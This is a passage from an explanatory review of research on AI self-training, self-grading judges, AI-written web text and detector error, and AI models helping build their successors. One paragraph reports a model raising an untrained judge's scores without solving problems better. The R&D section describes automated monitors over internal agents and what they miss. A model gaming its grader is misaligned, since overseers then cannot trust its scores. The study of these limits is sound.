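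The researchers also tracked the signal over 15 rounds of each of six methods, all with the same base model. With every method, it crossed the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by the rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for running all the rounds and about 47.2% for picking the best round by checking against the correct answers. These results support the rule, but running all 15 rounds is an easy alternative to beat, and six runs of one small model are a narrow test. The signal also gave a warning one round before the peak in further tests with Llama-3.1-8B and on programming problems.

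The paper also tests STaR, which checks its answers against known ones, so a late decline may not be limited to self-grading. The signal also can't restore a loop that has run out of new material. When the researchers added selected outside data after stopping, the average score on seven maths tests rose by another 2.1 points.

### Judging facts

Self-grading is less useful for factual questions, because checking a fact usually requires knowing it. Song and colleagues found almost no generation-verification gap on trivia, while Davidson and colleagues found one for facts that a model had only partly learned. Their further experiments suggest that the gap can also reopen. When they continued training their models on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer recall the earlier ones but could still recognise them fairly well. A model might therefore be able to use its own judgement to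 recover facts it can no longer state, though Davidson and colleagues did not test this.

Updated facts are more worrying, because models trained on a new answer to an old question gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. A self-grading loop could then let outdated answers into its training data. Commercial models showed a milder version of the problem with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

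Distillation may also weaken the judge. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller models in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families lost more of the ability to reject false statements than of the ability to accept true ones. More reasoning didn't fix this, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. In a self-training loop, more wrong answers would then pass the check.

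### Training a better judge

If the judge limits how much the loop can improve the model, training the judge might raise that limit. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that a model can often find the flaw in a solution if it can compare the solution with a correct one. They show one copy of the model the reference solution and ask it to criticise an attempt. A second copy, which doesn't see the reference, learns to give the same criticism and also receives a reward for correct verdicts.

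They tested this with Qwen3-8B on two groups of competition problems. It had solved the "hard" ones in fewer than 20% of attempts and the "hardest" ones in none of 32. The model wrote a solution, the judge criticised it, and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. Final accuracy on the hard problems was 20.6% with an untrained judge and 27.4% with the trained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 17.8% without a judge. On the hardest problems, training the judge roughly doubled accuracy, but only to 5.5%.

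When an untrained judge scored the model's solutions, the scores kept rising from one revision to the next while accuracy stayed flat, so the model was getting better at getting high scores rather than at solving the problem. With the trained judge, solutions accepted in later rounds were more likely to be correct.

Wu and Raghunathan then used the judge to train the model that writes the solutions, starting from a version that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve. The model practised revising its work in response to criticism and received a reward if the final solution was right. Its first attempts also improved, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest, while the same amount of extra RLVR added nothing. Most of this gain didn't depend on the trained judge. Across both sets of problems, first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the model criticised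 itself, and to 31.2% with the trained judge.

This result shows that a plateau under RLVR needn't be final, but the training still relies on external answers. The judge learns from reference solutions, and known answers determine the reward even in the version with self-criticism. The experiment also covers only one round of training, since the 20 rounds of revision change the solution and not the model. It therefore can't show whether a better solver and a better judge would keep improving each other.

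### Starting from topic names

The method in *On-Policy Self-Training*, from October 2026, gives up much more outside help. Sick and colleagues supply only the names of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". One round runs like this:

1. The model writes a question on a topic, along with its reasoning and an answer.
2. It answers the question again from scratch, then answers a paraphrase. If either result differs from the original answer, the question is dropped.
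3. The student attempts the question several times. If it gives the expected answer every time, the question is dropped as too easy.
4. The student writes a solution from the question alone. A teacher reads the same solution but also sees the original reasoning and answer as a hint. At each word, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next one.

The teacher is a running average of the student's recent versions, so one bad batch doesn't immediately change what the student learns. Without the averaging, nearly all the improvement disappeared.

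The next table gives average scores on tests of general knowledge, science and common sense for two small Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B. The averages with written reasoning also include GSM8K.

| | E2B, direct answers | E2B, written reasoning | E4B, direct answers | E4B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 58.4% | 46.1% | 71.3% |
| R-Zero, as reimplemented by Sick and colleagues | 41.8% | 61.6% | 47.0% | 72.9% |
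| On-policy self-training | 45.6% | 63.0% | 52.2% | 76.0% |
| Similar training on human questions and solutions | 46.6% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 75.3% |

These results come much closer to those of training on human data than one might expect from the puzzle experiments. But the largest gains were in direct answers, where the models had the most unused knowledge. E2B's MMLU score rose from 37.5% to 47.7% when it answered directly, but it had already scored 69.9% before training when it could reason first. Self-training raised that score by only 1.2 points. The gain on GSM8K, from 72.7% to 80.9% with reasoning both before and after training, is better evidence that the model's reasoning improved.

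Using the generated answer as a hint also makes the method less sensitive to mistakes than copying the answer would. Sick and colleagues switched off the filters and replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones. The student scored 40.8% on MMLU, compared with 42.7% when they replaced none. A model trained to copy the same answers fell to 33.1%, below where it started. However, a student whose teacher had no hints reached 40.6%, so the wrong hints may have done little harm because the teacher mostly ignored them.

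The model writes the questions and answers and also decides which to keep. Its filters test whether an answer is consistent, so consistent errors get through, as Sick and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has. Some outside guidance comes from the choice of topics, which were based on the subjects of the benchmarks. Training on three groups of topics at once raised scores on those subjects but lowered E2B's score on MATH-500, which the topics didn't cover, from 56.5% to 51.6%.

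The researchers ran the loop for up to 20 rounds. E2B's direct score on MMLU rose from 43.1% after three rounds to a peak of 47.7% after seven, and was 46.2% after both 12 and 20. This decline is far milder than R-Zero's, possibly because of the averaged teacher. The researchers found the best number of rounds from test scores, and they leave it to future work to develop a stopping rule that needs no labels.

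## What deployed models and the web show

The experiments described so far used small models trained on data the researchers controlled. Developers of the models that most people use keep their training data private, and it includes web text that earlier models may have written. Outsiders can estimate how much of the text on the web was written by models, but they can't see how much of it is used in training.

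### How much web text comes from models

The broadest estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as training data. The sample covers all languages and 71 snapshots from 2019 to August 2026, but leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They estimate that a language model had written or edited text on 24% of pages in the latest snapshot. The share was 33% for pages entirely in English and 17% for pages with no English.

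Other studies give very different figures. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined pages when they first appeared in the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl.

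| Study | Pages counted | Latest sample | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All ages and languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, all ages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
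| Graphite | English articles, newly published | Early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI-generated) |

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages, because text published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost all human. Age also explains how Graphite can report a plateau since early 2025 while the share across the whole web keeps rising. Suppose AI writes half of new pages, and new pages replace a quarter of the archive each year. An AI share of 10% across the archive would rise to 20% after one year and 27.5% after two.

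In that example the rise slows, but Visokay and colleagues found it sped up, from 4.6 percentage points per year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. The earlier period began when hardly any new text was AI-written, which explains part of the difference. Graphite also counts only articles, and other pages may have changed later.

AI text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. Its share was 12% on the most central domains and 28% on the least central, which include many small-business and personal sites. It was about 6% on .edu and .gov domains and 30% on .com. A developer who favours educational or well-linked sites would collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

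### How far detector errors could move the figures

All these studies rely on programs that detect AI writing. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the share of all pages it flags is

F = θs + (1 − θ)f

where θ is the true share of AI pages. Rearranging gives

θ = (F − f)/(s − f)

Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate, f, on old web pages. They have no comparable collection of web pages known to be AI-written, so they measure s, the share of AI text it catches, on test collections, which may not resemble the web. Open Pangram, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. On English test collections, it caught between 66% and 100% of AI text. If it flagged 25% of recent pages, the true share of AI-written pages could be from 21% to 33%.

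Visokay and colleagues estimate the detectors' error rates and the share of AI text together. Their 95% interval for the share is 22.9% to 24.4%, assuming that the error rates changed only once, after 2021. Most other versions of their model gave between 22.3% and 24.2%, but the version that assumed no change gave 27.7%. A small pilot that let one error rate drift from snapshot to snapshot gave between 9% and 22%. The estimates depend on these assumptions because a rise in flags can come from more AI text or from more false alarms, and the two can't be distinguished from the flags alone.

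Their second detector, Binoculars, gives another reason for caution. It caught 34% to 73% of AI text in tests, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. Under the researchers' model, this is because Binoculars misses nearly all AI text on the web, but many of Open Pangram's flags could instead be wrong. A commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags on old pages as errors. The researchers didn't run the commercial detector on recent pages, where it could have helped settle the question.

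Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram, but their figure for English pages is less than a third of that from Visokay and colleagues. Bestvater's team didn't correct for missed AI text, and they set a stricter threshold. Pew Research Center reports that at this threshold the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues also estimate that without the 500-character minimum, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, which is closer to Pew's 10% but still above it.

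Graphite's estimate is less sensitive to the choice of detector. Its 2025 version used a single detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Averaging three detectors with lower error rates reduced the estimate by only 3.3 percentage points. But Graphite measured how often detectors miss AI text using articles that models had written from a simple prompt, with no human editing. Texts that people write together with a model are harder to classify. Open Pangram caught 94% of them and Binoculars caught 34%.

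Strong evidence indicates that models now write or edit a large share of new English web text, but their share of all web text is much less certain.

### Whether this has harmed a deployed model

Nobody appears to have traced a fault in a deployed model to AI-written web text. Dolezal and colleagues argue that their findings turn model collapse from a theoretical risk into an empirical concern, but they studied web pages, not the models trained on them.

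The study found less variety in meaning among pages written by AI or with its help. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, two such pages had an average similarity of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for two human-written pages. Pages also became more alike in months with more AI text, though two things that both rise over the years will correlate even if neither causes the other. The study found no significant link between AI text and either factual errors or uniform style. Only fifty people checked the facts, so it could easily have missed a small increase in errors.

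The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo told Communications of the ACM that the web resembles accumulation more than replacement. New AI text joins existing human text, and developers can still use Common Crawl's archives from before 2022. Yarin Gal, whose group published the best-known collapse experiment, points out in the same article that people also select what they post, leaving out chatbot answers that are false or make no sense.

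Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula gives a rough idea of scale. If each model's predecessor wrote 24% of its training data and the rest was fresh human text, the counting model's risk would level off about 6% above the first model's. At 50%, it would level off 33% above. These figures probably don't carry over to real language models, whose output favours common phrasing and contains consistent mistakes, but they do show that a large share of AI text needn't cause a dramatic failure.

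Deployed models have kept improving while AI text has spread. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026, and earlier Epoch AI figures). Any collapse was therefore too mild to outweigh everything else developers did, at least on the abilities those benchmarks measure.

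Other improvements could easily hide a smaller loss. Developers filter web text, add computing power, pay people to write and grade answers, and train models on checked answers. Suppose AI text raises a model's error by 6%, and the error falls with the cube root of the amount of data. A developer who doubles the data will still see the error fall, by 16% instead of 21%. Without a second model trained on clean text, the developer wouldn't know about the loss. Yunzhen Feng, who has studied synthetic data at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that careless mixing may show up mainly as cost, because reaching the same performance takes more data and computing.

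Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of variety, which a model can lose while its accuracy rises. Even if users noticed such a loss, it might come from the later training that teaches a model to give answers people like.

### What developers report about their own loops

Developers also train models on synthetic data deliberately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's smaller models improved at coding when trained on data from its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Training the largest model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse.

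Meta then had the model write both a solution and a set of tests, ran them, and had the model revise the solution if anything failed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Meta says this feedback let the model learn from its mistakes. Because the model also wrote the tests, a wrong solution could still pass if the tests shared its misunderstanding, but running the code is still an outside check on what the program does. Meta gives no scores for the unchecked version, so the size of the difference is unknown.

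Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that a student with 14 billion parameters beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| MATH, competition problems | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 3.0% | 39.4% |

Phi-4 also did better on American competition problems from November 2024, which came out after Microsoft had collected the model's training data, so it is less likely to have memorised the answers. Its score on facts is very low, partly because Microsoft trained it to decline questions it probably couldn't answer, and partly because a small model has less room for facts.

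The training data was better than GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Microsoft started from selected human-written sources, had models criticise and rewrite their drafts, chose questions by how well repeated answers agreed, and tested code by running it. The student therefore learned from people and from a teacher with extra help, and beat the teacher working without that help. Microsoft's comparison doesn't show that the student would beat GPT-4o if GPT-4o had the same help.

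Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes something closer to each generation of models training on the previous one's output. Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions, answers and code for the pretraining of Qwen3. The new models were better than the old ones, so models can improve even when trained on large amounts of a predecessor's text. Alibaba also roughly doubled the total training data, to 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison can't show how much the synthetic data contributed.

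The same report compares two ways of improving an eight-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6%, while its pass@64 stayed at 90.0%. Learning from a larger teacher's word probabilities raised pass@1 to 74.4% and pass@64 to 93.3%, with about a tenth of the computing time. The pass@1 gain is substantial, but the pass@64 difference is one problem out of 30.

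Moonshot AI ran a cleaner test of synthetic text for *Kimi K2* (2025). It used a model to reword human-written articles and checked each new version against the original. Training ten times on the original text gave 23.8% on SimpleQA, while training once on each of ten rewordings gave 28.9%. The facts still came from people, which suggests that synthetic data can make existing information easier to learn. However, the test involved only one round of rewording and fixed human sources.

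These are companies' reports about their own products, and companies have little reason to report self-training loops that failed, which is partly why Meta's admission is valuable. The successful examples all added something to the teacher's plain output, such as executed code, human sources or a stronger model.

### Models that help build their successors

A model can also help build its successor by writing software, running experiments and analysing results. This differs from self-training because the successor does not have to learn from anything the older model wrote. A mistake in the code can still harm the new model, for instance by removing useful training data, but experiments can expose the mistake by measuring what happens.

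Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude does at least large parts under close direction, but it does none of the work fully autonomously.

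The figure in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* is Anthropic's own measurement, based on internal messages and other records. According to the article, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI work is risky.

The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. It could go faster if Claude also sped up the rest, or slower if people had to spend more time checking. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

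The published figures also do not show how often Claude's research is wrong. In August, about 30,000 agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor examined their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Both systems check for dangerous or worrying behaviour, so a badly designed experiment could pass both.

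OpenAI makes a similar claim with less detail. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says that, by its own measurements, it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

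If these figures are accurate, AI systems are doing much more of the work that produces new models. The figures don't measure whether a model improves by training on its own answers.

### What outsiders would need to know

The computer scientist Diyi Yang told Communications of the ACM that research on model collapse and diversity has suffered because the training details and intermediate versions of large models are mostly not public. Outsiders who test a finished model can't tell what its scores would have been with different training data.

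The most informative thing a developer could disclose would be a controlled comparison of two small models. One model would train on web data that includes pages a detector flags as AI-written. The other would train on the same data with those pages replaced by human-written ones on similar subjects, since removing them without replacement would also change the amount and range of the data. The developer could then compare the models' accuracy, recall of rare facts and variety of output. Repeating the comparison with a larger pair would show whether any difference grows with size.

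A developer that deliberately trains on synthetic data could report which models generated it, what share of the training tokens it supplied, and how often the checks accepted wrong answers in a sample that people reviewed. The developer could also publish both pass@1 and pass@k for each model generation, using the same problems and settings, to show whether better first answers came with a narrower range of solutions.

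Developers could report the share of synthetic text in their training data and the results of paired training runs without releasing the data itself. Anthropic's figures on AI-led research are totals drawn from private records, and the company believes other developers could produce the same measurements and have a third party validate them. An auditor with access to a developer's data could likewise validate its figures on synthetic text and paired runs.
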